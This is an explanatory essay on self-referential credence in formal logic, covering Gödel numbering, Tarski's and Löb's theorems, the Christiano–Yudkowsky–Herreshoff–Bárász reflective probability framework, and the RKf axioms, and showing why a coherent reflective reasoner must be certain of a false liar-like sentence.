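# When a Self-Reflective Reasoner Is Certain of Something False or Unprovable

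## How credence, proof and truth are expected to line up

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reasoner assigns to a sentence. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists study idealised reasoners that have a credence in every sentence of some formal language, and a few of these languages contain sentences about the reasoner's own credences. One such sentence is "The reasoner's credence in this sentence is below 1." It resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), people often credit the discovery of the liar sentence to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

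Such a sentence is true if the reasoner's credence in it is below 1, and false otherwise. A reasoner with credence 1 is therefore completely sure of something false. If its credence is lower and it knows its own credences, it can work out that the sentence is true, which seems as good a reason as there could be for moving to 1. Certainty here means a credence of exactly 1, so 0.999 does not count. This is puzzling because people expect certainty to go together with proof and truth, both of which need to be defined first.

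### Theories, proofs and models

A theory is a set of axioms in a formal language, together with rules for inferring new statements from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers plus a principle of induction. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language.

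Proof concerns strings of symbols, which must be about something before a sentence can be true. A model supplies that meaning with a collection of objects and an interpretation of the vocabulary under which all the axioms hold. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a sentence of arithmetic is called "true" if it holds in that model. Nonstandard models satisfy the same axioms but also contain objects beyond every ordinary number. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can rule them out, and a reasoner that puts its credence in the wrong model will believe false things about ordinary numbers.

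If a language has a symbol for credence, a definition of truth must specify what that symbol stands for. Here P is the function that gives the reasoner's actual credences, and 'P' is the symbol for it in the reasoner's own language. A sentence containing 'P' is true if it holds of the ordinary numbers when 'P' stands for P. The laws of probability don't require the reasoner's credences about 'P' to match P. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an explanation of a 2013 draft paper, gives the example of a function that assigns credence 1 to some sentence and credence 0 to the statement that the sentence has credence 1. This function obeys the laws of probability, but the reasoner is wrong about its own credence in the sentence.

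### Credence as weight on models

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three laws for sentences: no credence is negative, every logical truth has credence 1, and if two sentences cannot both hold, the credence of "one or the other" is the sum of their credences. Contradictions therefore have credence 0, and logically equivalent sentences have the same credence.

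We can also picture P by giving every model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and letting P(x) be the total weight of the models in which x holds. Suppose half the weight is on a model where x and y both hold, 0.3 on a model where only x holds, and 0.2 on a model where neither does. Then P(x) is 0.8, P(y) is 0.5, and the probability of "x or not x" is 1 because it holds in every model.

Any weighting of models gives coherent credences. The converse is less obvious but also true, and the *Walkthrough* shows this by building a theory at random from a list of all the sentences in the language. Whenever the theory so far leaves a sentence open, a biased coin toss determines whether the sentence or its negation is added. The probability of adding the sentence equals its credence given what is already in the theory. After infinitely many steps the theory is complete and consistent, so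 it has a model. The probability that the finished theory contains a sentence x is exactly its credence P(x), so coherent credences always behave like a weighting of models.

On this view, a sentence has credence 1 when the models in which it is false have total weight 0. A sentence is provable only if there are no such models, so a reasoner can be certain of a sentence it cannot prove.

### How arithmetic produces self-reference

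The sentence at the start used the words "this sentence", but the language of arithmetic has no such phrase. Kurt Gödel got around this by coding sentences as numbers. In the scheme given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol 0 has the number 1, the successor mark ' (which turns a number into the next one) has 2, and the equals sign has 5. The code for a string of symbols is a product of successive primes, with the symbols' numbers as the exponents. So "0 = 0" is the sequence 1, 5, 1, and its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factorising a code recovers the string. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2, or 0', the numeral for one. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they have codes too, and arithmetic can express the relation "n is the code of a proof of the formula with code m". The symbol 'P' can likewise apply to code numbers.

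The diagonal lemma turns this into self-reference. For any property A of numbers that the language can express, there is a sentence D for which the theory proves "D if and only if the code of D has property A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* builds D by substitution. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the numeral for x into the formula whose code is x gives a result whose code has property A". B(x) has a code of its own, k. Replacing x with the numeral for k gives the sentence B(k), which is about the result of putting that numeral into the formula with code k. That formula is B(x), so the result is B(k) itself. B(k) therefore holds exactly when its own code has property A, so it can serve as D.

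MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Theorem* introduces the formal version of the trick through an English one by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Writing the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" after its own quotation produces a liar sentence that doesn't use the word "this".

The lemma need not produce a paradox. For example, let A be "is an even number". In the coding above, every sentence has an even code, because the first exponent is at least 1 and so 2 is always a factor. The lemma then gives a sentence equivalent to "the code of this sentence is even", which is true and easy to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking talk of self-reference too literally, since the lemma guarantees only that two statements provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The puzzle about credence requires only the shared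 truth value. Applying the lemma to "'P'(x) < 1" gives a sentence, L, that holds exactly when its own credence is below 1.

The diagonal lemma also yields Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem, that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for the sentences of its own language. Suppose some formula Tr applied to the code of x exactly when x held, for every sentence x. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not Tr", would then give a sentence that holds exactly when Tr does not apply to its code, a contradiction. The usual responses are to discuss truth only in a separate, richer language, or to let some sentences be neither true nor false. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, describes a different approach by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff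 and Mihály Bárász. They keep a single language and give it a symbol for its own subjective probability instead of a truth predicate. L is the counterpart of the liar sentence in such a language.

Gödel's argument uses provability where Tarski's uses truth, which avoids the contradiction. The lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G". If the theory proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove that G has a proof, which is equivalent to the negation of G. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G. It follows that no number is the code of a proof of G, so G is true. Because G is unprovable, the axioms also have a model in which G is false. That model contains an object that satisfies the formula "x is the code of a proof of G". The theory can prove, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it is not such a code, so this object must be a nonstandard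 number.

The second incompleteness theorem follows because the reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to carry out within the theory. The theory therefore proves "if this theory is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent. So no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this result by showing that such a theory proves "if x is provable, then x" only where it already proves x. Consistency can still be proved by other means, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved it for Peano arithmetic using a principle from outside that theory.

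### Three expectations about certainty

For a reasoner that works from a given theory, it is natural to expect that:

- whatever is provable is certain;
- whatever is certain is provable;
- whatever is certain is true, a principle known as factivity.

It is easy to show that an ideally coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms is also certain of every provable sentence. A standard result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its credence) never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. A proof uses finitely many axioms, so if the reasoner is certain of each one, the sum is zero and the reasoner is certain of the theorem. Real people and computers constantly fall short of this ideal, because it requires certainty even about theorems that nobody has found yet.

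*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) gives a good reason to expect certainty to require proof. Bayesian learning multiplies and rescales credences, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. To be able to learn, a reasoner should therefore give positive credence to every sentence that logic does not rule out. The paper calls such credences strongly Cournot, after Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Equivalently, only logically valid sentences get credence 1. For a reasoner that also accepts some axioms, the corresponding condition is that only theorems get credence 1.

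Factivity, the principle that whatever a reasoner is certain of is true, needs less defence, since being certain and wrong is about as bad as a belief can get. It also follows if the axioms are true and the reasoner is certain only of what can be proved from them. But a reasoner can satisfy factivity and still be certain of unprovable statements. One that assigns probability 1 to the standard model of arithmetic is certain of every arithmetical truth and of no arithmetical falsehood, and many of those truths are unprovable.

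Both factivity and the demand for proof can fail without self-reference. For example, an infinitely thin dart might be thrown at a board so that no point is favoured over any other. The board has uncountably many points, and at most countably many of them can have a positive real probability, so if none is favoured, each has probability 0. Wherever the dart lands, the reasoner was wrongly certain before the throw that it would not land at that exact point.

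Some philosophers think this is an artefact of using real numbers, and that a possible event should get an infinitesimal probability, above 0 but smaller than every positive real. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, argues that there can be too many possibilities for this to work. Pruss also endorses an argument by Timothy Williamson about a fair coin tossed forever. Let p be the probability that every toss comes up heads. The tosses from the second onwards form a sequence just like the whole one, so the probability that they all come up heads is also p. The whole sequence also needs heads on the first toss, which has probability 1/2, so p is half of p. Therefore p is 0, even if infinitesimals are allowed. Hofweber (2018) replies that the argument from the number of possibilities misunderstands the role of numbers in measuring probability, and that suitable infinitesimal-valued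 measures exist for any collection of events. The dispute is unresolved, but on the ordinary 0-to-1 scale of credence, the dart is a counterexample to factivity.

The other failure involves only whole numbers. A coherent reasoner can put all its weight on a single model, or equivalently all its credence on one complete extension of its theory, so that every sentence gets credence 0 or 1. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers, called Goodstein sequences, all eventually reach 0. The theorem is true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, so it holds in some models of Peano arithmetic and fails in others. A reasoner with all its weight on a model where the theorem holds is certain of an unprovable truth. If the theorem fails in the chosen model, the reasoner is certain of the false claim that some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0, even though its credences are coherent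 and it is right about every theorem of Peano arithmetic.

This reasoner is obviously dogmatic, but we can fix that. We list all the sentences that the theory cannot refute, and for each one we pick a model of the theory in which it holds. We then give the chosen models weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every sentence that the theory cannot refute now has positive credence, so only theorems have credence 1. If the axioms are true, factivity also holds again.

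Not everyone will want credences to be strongly Cournot, because Hutter and colleagues show that such credences conflict with the Gaifman condition. That condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, sets the credence of "every number has property A" to the limit of the credences that 0 has it, that 0 and 1 both have it, and so on. Gödel's G illustrates the conflict. The theory proves, number by number, that 0 is not the code of a proof of G, that 1 is not, and so on, so every finite batch of these claims has credence 1. The Gaifman condition then gives G itself credence 1, though the theory cannot prove it. This certainty is hard to count as a mistake, because the reasoner reached it by generalising correctly about the ordinary numbers.

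### What self-reference adds

In all these cases, the reasoner's credence doesn't affect what is true. Goodstein's theorem is true at any credence, and a reasoner that is certain of its negation can correct the error by moving some weight to models in which the theorem holds. But the truth of L depends on the reasoner's credence in it. If the reasoner lowers that credence from 1 to 0.9, L changes from false to true.

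The mixture of models that removed dogmatism still keeps the reasoner from being certain of L. Its credence in L is then below 1, which makes L true, but the reasoner is unsure whether its credence is below 1. So it avoids a false certainty by not knowing its own credences, which is a strange thing to ask of a careful reasoner.

Trusting one's own certainty doesn't help either. Suppose a coherent reasoner, certain of arithmetic, is also certain of one instance of factivity, namely that if L has credence 1, then L. Since L amounts to "L does not have credence 1", this instance amounts to "if L has credence 1, then it doesn't", which is equivalent to "L does not have credence 1", and so to L itself. The reasoner is therefore certain of L, which makes both L and the instance of factivity false. This argument is the core of a theorem about knowledge that Richard Montague published in 1963. According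 to the theorem, a theory with enough arithmetic is inconsistent if it holds that everything knowable is true, that this principle is itself knowable, and that knowability covers arithmetic and its logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a full proof.

Even if a reasoner declines to trust its own certainty in this way, accurate enough knowledge of its own credences is enough to push its credence in L to 1. Neither dogmatic weighting nor an infinitely thin dart explains its certainty in that case.

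## A coherent reasoner that must be certain of a falsehood

The framework in Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász's 2013 draft lets a coherent reasoner describe its own credences with almost perfect accuracy. The small remaining inaccuracy matters for L, because every reasoner of this kind must be certain of L even though L is false.

The idea was Christiano's, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). Yudkowsky recounts in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that Christiano brought it to a week-long workshop, where the four proved that one version after another couldn't work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that seemed to work. They hoped it would help an AI trust a successor that reasons with equally strong mathematics, which Löb's theorem seems to prevent.

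In an excerpt from the draft, published by MIRI, the authors explain why they disliked letting some sentences be neither true nor false. Languages that allow this have no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and they don't limit how many sentences can be undefined. With self-reference, many properties of interest become undefined along with the paradoxes. A probability, by contrast, still carries information about a sentence that the reasoner can't settle. People already treat most meaningful claims as more or less probable, so the authors think very little is lost by giving a few more sentences intermediate probabilities.

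So they keep coherence and classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false, and give up only exactness. The reasoner may be wrong about its own credences, but only by an amount smaller than any positive rational number.

### Why exact self-knowledge is contradictory

The construction starts from a base theory, such as Peano arithmetic or set theory, and adds the symbol 'P' to its language. The base theory has no axioms about what 'P' means. The reasoner's credence function P is coherent, covers every sentence of the enlarged language and gives credence 1 to the base theory. The remaining step is to make the reasoner's beliefs about 'P' match P.

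*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) notes that an introspection principle is inconsistent with the laws of probability once sentences can describe their own probability. The principle is the obvious requirement that if P(x) is some number r, the reasoner should be certain that 'P'(x) = r. One of its examples is a sentence, π, that is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in π is below 1/2. An introspective reasoner can't consistently assign π any probability. If P(π) is 1/2 or more, the reasoner is certain that it is, and so is certain that π is false, which makes P(π) 0. If P(π) is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain of that too, and so is certain of π, which makes P(π) 1.

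We might try to escape by using intervals instead of exact values. The *Walkthrough* considers a two-way reflection principle of this kind, for every sentence x and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(x) < b if and only if P(a < 'P'(x) < b) = 1.

Read from left to right, the equivalence means that whenever the reasoner's credence lies in an interval, the reasoner is certain that it does. Read from right to left, it means that whenever the reasoner is certain that its credence lies in an interval, it is correct.

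No coherent function satisfies this principle, because L leads to a contradiction. Suppose first that P(L) is below 1. The principle, read from left to right, implies that the reasoner is certain that 'P'(L) < 1. That is equivalent to L, so P(L) is 1, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose that P(L) is 1. The reasoner is then certain that 'P'(L) < 1, because this is equivalent to L. The principle, read from right to left, implies that P(L) is below 1, again a contradiction.

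### Outer reflection

The authors' solution is to keep only the left-to-right half:

if a < P(x) < b, then P(a < 'P'(x) < b) = 1.

*reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later post on the framework, calls this the outer reflection principle because it is a statement about the reasoner in a separate language, not one of the reasoner's own sentences. If P(x) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that 'P'(x) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and within every narrower interval around 0.7 with rational endpoints. It need not be certain that 'P'(x) is exactly 0.7.

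The principle also implies that if the reasoner gives any positive credence to "a ≤ 'P'(x) ≤ b", then P(x) is in fact between a and b inclusive. To see why, suppose that P(x) is greater than b. Then the reasoner is certain that 'P'(x) is greater than b, so it gives credence 0 to "a ≤ 'P'(x) ≤ b". The same happens if P(x) is less than a.

Outer reflection has to cover sentences that contain 'P'. A typo in the draft's main theorem at first left these sentences out, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this made the theorem trivial, since a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. A reply explained why the intended version excludes such functions, using a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in it is below 0.5. If the reasoner gave the sentence credence 0, it would be certain that this credence was below 0.5, and so would be certain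 of the sentence. Credence 1 would likewise make it certain that the sentence was false.

### Why such a reasoner exists

The draft's main theorem is that some coherent function P satisfies outer reflection. This matters because outer reflection would be of little use if it were contradictory too. The theorem is hard to prove because P has to contain correct beliefs about itself. We can't first choose the reasoner's credences and then add its beliefs about them, because adding those beliefs changes the credences.

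The *Walkthrough* sketches the way around this, using the set of all coherent functions on the enlarged language that are certain of the base theory. The set isn't empty, since we can put all the weight on a single model of the base theory. It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. It is also compact, which roughly means that a sequence of functions in the set can't converge to something outside it.

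For any function Q in this set, whether or not it satisfies outer reflection, Q's reflection axioms are all the true statements of the form "a < Q(x) < b", with 'P' written in place of Q. For example, if Q(x) is 0.7, one of them is "0.6 < 'P'(x) < 0.8". The proof maps Q to all the functions in the set that assign probability 1 to each of Q's reflection axioms. There is always at least one such function. To construct it, we take a model of the base theory and interpret 'P' as Q in that model. The base theory has no axioms about 'P', so this interpretation can't contradict it. A function that puts all its weight on the resulting model assigns probability 1 to each of Q's reflection axioms.

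The map sends each function Q to a set of functions, which usually does not include Q itself. If it does, then Q is certain of its own reflection axioms, which is what outer reflection requires. So the proof needs a function that belongs to its own set, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The theorem applies to any map with a closed graph that sends each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset of that set.

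A closed graph means that the relation still holds in the limit. If the functions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, the functions R₁, R₂, … approach R, and each Rₙ is certain of the reflection axioms of Qₙ, then R must be certain of the reflection axioms of Q. To check this, suppose that Q(x) lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.8. Then Qₙ(x) does too for all large enough n, so Rₙ is certain that 'P'(x) lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the limit R is also certain of it. The inequalities must be strict because, if the interval included its endpoints and Q(x) were exactly 0.6, the values Qₙ(x) could approach 0.6 from below without ever being in the interval.

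The theorem shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it, which is why Yudkowsky calls the theory "nonconstructive". Coherence alone, even without reflection, prevents any ordinary algorithm from computing P. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that a coherent function that is certain of Peano arithmetic must also be certain of the output of every computation that eventually halts, however long it takes. A comment on Yudkowsky's post makes a stronger point, that no program can give an answer for every sentence while putting all the theorems of Peano arithmetic above 1/2 and all the sentences it refutes below 1/2.

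Another commenter complained that the draft didn't show P to be definable in the reasoner's own language, and suspected that it relied on a separate language without saying so. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents later results by its author and Sam Eisenstat that partly answer both complaints. They construct a definable reflective function, and then one that a program can approach by revising its answers forever, although the program can never mark an answer as final.

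### A liar with threshold 0.3

Yudkowsky's example of a probabilistic liar is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it W, so that W holds exactly when 'P'(W) < 0.3. Outer reflection rules out every credence in W but one:

- If P(W) is below 0.3, the reasoner is certain that it is. The reasoner is then certain of W, so P(W) is 1, a contradiction.
- If P(W) is above 0.3, the reasoner is certain of that instead. It is then certain that W is false, so P(W) is 0, another contradiction.

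P(W) must therefore be exactly 0.3. This value doesn't cause a contradiction because the reasoner can't tell that its credence is exactly 0.3. It is certain that 'P'(W) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but gives credence 0.3 to "'P'(W) is slightly below 0.3" and credence 0.7 to "'P'(W) is not below 0.3". The first of these credences matches its credence in W, as it should.

The map from the existence proof gives the same result. If Q(W) is 0.2, Q's reflection axioms entail 'P'(W) < 0.3, so every function that Q maps to assigns W credence 1. If Q(W) is 0.4, they all assign it credence 0. If Q(W) is 0.3, the reflection axioms put 'P'(W) extremely close to 0.3 but don't determine whether it is below 0.3. The credence in W can then be anything from 0 to 1, including 0.3, so 0.3 is the only value of Q(W) that the map can return unchanged.

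W is false, since the reasoner's credence in it is 0.3 and not less. But the reasoner thought W was more likely false than true, so it made no serious mistake.

Outer reflection doesn't always determine a single credence. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers "truth-tellers", sentences that hold exactly when their own credence is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, a credence of 1 supports itself, because the reasoner is certain that the credence is above 0.3 and so is certain of the sentence. A credence of 0 supports itself in the same way, and 0.3 is also possible. A liar sentence has only one possible credence, its threshold, because any credence above or below that would contradict itself.

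### Why L has credence 1

L is the liar sentence whose threshold is 1. The derivation of its credence has five steps:

1. Suppose that P(L) is below 1. Credences are never negative, so P(L) lies strictly between −1 and 1.
2. By outer reflection, the reasoner is certain that 'P'(L) lies strictly between −1 and 1.
3. By coherence, the reasoner is also certain of everything that follows from this, including 'P'(L) < 1.
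4. The base theory proves that L holds if and only if 'P'(L) < 1. The reasoner is certain of the base theory, so it is certain of L.
5. P(L) is therefore 1, which contradicts the supposition. Since no credence exceeds 1, P(L) must be exactly 1.

The argument about W had a second half, which showed that a credence above the threshold was also impossible. That half doesn't apply to L, because its threshold is 1 and no credence can be higher. A reasoner with credence 0.3 in W divides its credence between "my credence is slightly below 0.3" and "my credence is not below 0.3", whereas for L it puts all of its credence in "my credence is slightly below 1".

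L is false, because it would be true only if P(L) were below 1, and P(L) is 1. A commenter named Stuart gave essentially this argument under Yudkowsky's post and concluded that the system assigns probability 1 to a false result.

L is also unprovable. In any model of the base theory, we can read 'P' as the function that gives every sentence the value 1, even contradictions. This credence function is incoherent, but it violates no axiom of the base theory. On this reading, "'P'(L) < 1" is false, and so is L. A provable sentence is true in every model of the axioms, so the base theory does not prove L. It doesn't refute L either, because L is true if we read 'P' as constantly 0.

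The reasoner is also certain of its own reflection axioms, but L doesn't follow from the base theory even with all of these added. In the intended model of the base theory, with 'P' interpreted as P itself, all of P's reflection axioms are true and L is false.

In this framework, a sentence can have probability 1 without being provable, which is easy to overlook. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a post about how agents might cooperate by reasoning about each other, treats the two properties as interchangeable. A commenter objected that L is a counterexample, since it must have probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. The post now opens with a note that its framing is "somewhat confused".

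Stuart also worried that if we can prove that P(L) is 1, the system might prove it too. It would then disprove L, and the negation of L would be a theorem with credence 0. Christiano replied that the system can't follow our proof. The five steps above rely on the general principle behind the reflection axioms, and the reasoner gives that principle credence 0 even though it is certain of each separate axiom.

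### A mistake about itself

Because L is equivalent to "'P'(L) < 1", the reasoner is certain that its credence in L is below 1. It is wrong about its own state of mind, since its credence in L is 1. The table compares its answers about W and L with the facts.

| Statement | Reasoner's credence in it | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Its credence in W is between 0.29 and 0.31 | 1 | Yes |
| Its credence in W is below 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
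| Its credence in L is above 0.999 | 1 | Yes |
| Its credence in L is below 1 | 1 | No |
| Its credence in L is exactly 1 | 0 | Yes |

The reasoner is certain that its credence in L is above every rational number less than 1, including 0.999999. It is also certain that its credence is not 1. Any 'P'(L) that satisfies all of this is below 1 by less than every positive rational, so it must be a nonstandard number. Bayesian learning won't correct the mistake, since the reasoner gives the truth credence 0.

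The error is too small to matter if we only want to know how confident the reasoner is, because its answer is correct to any number of decimal places. But it does matter if we want to rely on whatever the reasoner is certain of, because it is completely certain of something false.

The *Walkthrough* quotes a passage concluding that Tarski's theorem is, in a way, a by-product of insisting on infinite precision about certainty. This is reasonable for W, where the tiny error leaves the reasoner suitably unsure. It is less comforting for L, because L is itself about complete certainty, so the tiny error determines whether L is true or false.

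### Does a one-way principle say enough?

In an early objection under Yudkowsky's post, Abram Demski argued that outer reflection holds in only one direction and so may imply very little. Demski compared it with existing theories of truth. Ideally, "x is true" would hold if and only if x does, but Tarski's theorem prevents this, and many theories keep only one direction. Those that keep "if x, then x is true", which logicians call glut theories, have too many truths, sometimes including both a sentence and its negation. Those that keep "if x is true, then x", called gap theories, have too few.

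Demski thought outer reflection looked like the first half of a glut theory. Glut theories already existed, and Demski thought we should judge them by how many sentences also satisfy the second half. The draft had no result on how many do. Demski asked what would stop someone from satisfying outer reflection trivially, by making the reasoner certain of every statement of the form "a < 'P'(x) < b".

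Christiano answered that coherence would. The reasoner can't be certain both that 'P'(x) is above 0.5 and that it is below 0.5, so being certain of the correct intervals prevents it from being certain of incompatible ones. Christiano also pointed out that part of the missing half follows from the principle, because, as shown above, any positive credence in "a ≤ 'P'(x) ≤ b" makes it true of P. The reasoner can therefore say that a credence is within 0.00001 of 70%, but not that it is exactly 70%. Christiano would have preferred exact statements but considered this a modest limitation, like never relying on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers in code.

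I think this disposes of the charge of triviality.

 A principle that said next to nothing could not force P(W) to be 0.3 or P(L) to be 1.

Demski then suggested a stronger converse, that if the reasoner is certain that a < 'P'(x) < b, then a < P(x) < b. Christiano replied that this isn't quite right, because P(x) might equal a or b. L is an example, since the reasoner is certain that −1 < 'P'(L) < 1, but P(L) = 1. Demski accepted the correction and concluded that we should read the system's "greater than" as "greater than or equal to".

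Another commenter worried that the authors were "leaving money on the table", and said the tiny error would be satisfying if we knew that nothing better was possible. L shows that Demski's stronger converse can't be added. The other suggestion in the discussion was to use closed intervals, which include their endpoints, but a reply reported that attempts had failed so far. W rules them out, at least for a principle that covers every sentence. If P(W) were 0.3 or more, the reasoner would be certain that 'P'(W) ≥ 0.3, and so certain that W was false. If P(W) were below 0.3, there would be a rational number b between P(W) and 0.3, and the reasoner would be certain that 'P'(W) ≤ b, and so certain of W. Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent reasoner can satisfy the closed version.

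## Axioms that let certainty be wrong

Christiano and colleagues constructed a credence function first and then found that it had to be certain of L. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) instead start with laws for the symbol 'P' and ask which of them are consistent with one another. "Type-free" means that 'P' also applies to sentences that contain 'P', such as L. The laws, which do not include factivity, are meant to be weak enough to serve as common ground, so that philosophers can test more controversial principles against them.

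### The Kaplan-Montague clash

The authors had to choose between factivity and necessitation. Factivity is the axiom "if 'P'(x) = 1, then x", for every sentence x. Necessitation is the rule that whenever the theory proves x, it also proves 'P'(x) = 1. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't have both. *On the pure logic of justified belief* (Schuster and Horsten, 2022) gives a short proof that carries over to credences. As noted earlier, the instance of factivity for L is equivalent to L itself, so a theory with factivity proves L. If the theory also has necessitation, it proves 'P'(L) = 1, which contradicts L and makes the theory inconsistent.

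The proof uses only one fact about probability, that no credence exceeds 1, and the same argument works for truth and for knowledge. Theories of truth in the style of Kripke and Feferman respond by keeping factivity and dropping necessitation, and those in the style of Friedman and Sheard do the reverse. Schuster and Horsten argue that the contradiction needs just one application of necessitation, which any finite reasoner can manage, so it doesn't depend on an idealised reasoner that can apply necessitation to everything it proves.

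Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb keep necessitation. The usual axioms of probability give necessary truths probability 1, but their language has no word for "necessary", so they use provability instead. The laws of mathematics are necessary, and the laws of rational credence presumably are too. If so, anything that follows from these laws is also necessary and should have credence 1, even if it contains 'P'.

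Factivity is easier to give up for credence than for truth. "It's true that it's raining, but it isn't raining" is absurd, while "I was certain it was raining, but it wasn't" is an ordinary admission of error. According to Cieśliński and colleagues, the only principle in the literature that implies factivity is regularity, which allows credence 1 only for necessary truths. Most philosophers reject regularity, and Cieśliński and colleagues note that it seems natural to give credence 1 to a simple observation, even though what we observe could have been otherwise. Some theories of infinitesimal probability include regularity, but they become inconsistent if we add necessitation and let 'P' apply to itself.

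The example of observation counts against regularity but not against factivity, since a reasoner could be certain of many contingent observations and be right every time. The clash itself, together with examples like the infinitely thin dart, is a better argument against factivity.

Without factivity, there is also little reason to accept a weaker rule that lets us infer x from a proof that x has credence 1. The authors remark that such a proof gives no compelling reason to think x is true. Outer reflection is an extreme example, because the proof that P(L) is 1 also shows that L is false.

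### The laws of RKf

The authors call their system RKf, for "Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite", after Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability its standard axioms. Credences in RKf are rational numbers, and its laws are, in plain words:

1. The axioms of a background theory hold. This theory covers the rational numbers and includes Peano arithmetic, and its induction principle also applies to formulas that contain 'P'.
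2. Each sentence has exactly one credence.
3. Only sentences have credences, and every credence is between 0 and 1 inclusive.
4. If a sentence does not contain 'P', it has credence 1 if and only if it is true.
5. The credence of "x or y" is at least that of x and at least that of y.
6. The credence of "x or y" is the credence of x plus the credence of y, minus the credence of "x and y".
7. The credence of "not x" is 1 minus the credence of x.
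8. Whatever RKf proves has credence 1, and provably so. This is necessitation.

These laws are enough for ordinary reasoning with probabilities. Suppose the reasoner is certain of "if x then y", which is equivalent to "not x or y". Laws 6 and 7 then imply that the credence of y equals the credence of x plus the credence of "not x and y". So y is at least as probable as x, and a reasoner that is certain of x must also be certain of y.

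RKf has no law about the reasoner's knowledge of its own credences, because most of the natural candidates contradict the other laws. We can extend RKf with words for empirical matters, but we should then add empirical facts as premises, not axioms. Otherwise, law 8 would make the reasoner certain of all of them.

### No doubt about mathematics

Law 4 restores factivity for sentences that don't contain 'P' and adds its converse, so such a sentence has credence 1 if and only if it is true. We can't extend this law to all sentences, because L is true only if its credence is below 1. But on the intended interpretation, the reasoner is certain of every mathematical truth that its language can express, and by law 7 it gives every mathematical falsehood credence 0.

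So the reasoner is certain of much that no one can prove from its axioms. For example, it is certain that its background theory is consistent, which that theory can't prove. The remark about proofs of probability 1 doesn't apply here either, because if RKf proves that a mathematical sentence has credence 1, law 4 immediately gives a proof of the sentence itself. Only sentences that contain 'P' can be certain and false.

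Law 4 is a strong requirement for a system described as minimal. It rules out any uncertainty about mathematics, even about unsettled conjectures. It also means that no algorithm can compute the reasoner's credences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers an older framework that also gives every arithmetical truth credence 1, and proves that no formula of arithmetic can define such credences. If one did, "has credence 1" would define truth for the sentences of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The same argument applies to law 4. Arithmetic can define anything that a program can approach by revising its answers forever, so law 4 excludes even the reflective function that a program can approach in this way.

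### What the laws allow for L

RKf proves that L is equivalent to "'P'(L) < 1", so by law 8 the reasoner is certain of this equivalence. Its credence in "'P'(L) < 1" therefore equals its credence in L, and its credence in "'P'(L) = 1" is 1 minus that. The table shows what follows for three possible credences.

| Credence in L | Is L true? | Credence in "'P'(L) = 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | It is certain of L, which is false |
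| 0.9 | Yes | 0.1 | It is unsure whether it is certain of L |
| 0 | Yes | 1 | It is certain that L is false, although L is true |

In the last and strangest case, the reasoner gives L credence 0 while being certain that it gives L credence 1. A reasoner whose credence in L is strictly between 0 and 1 avoids false certainty about L, but only because it doesn't know its own credences. Outer reflection excludes all these cases except the first.

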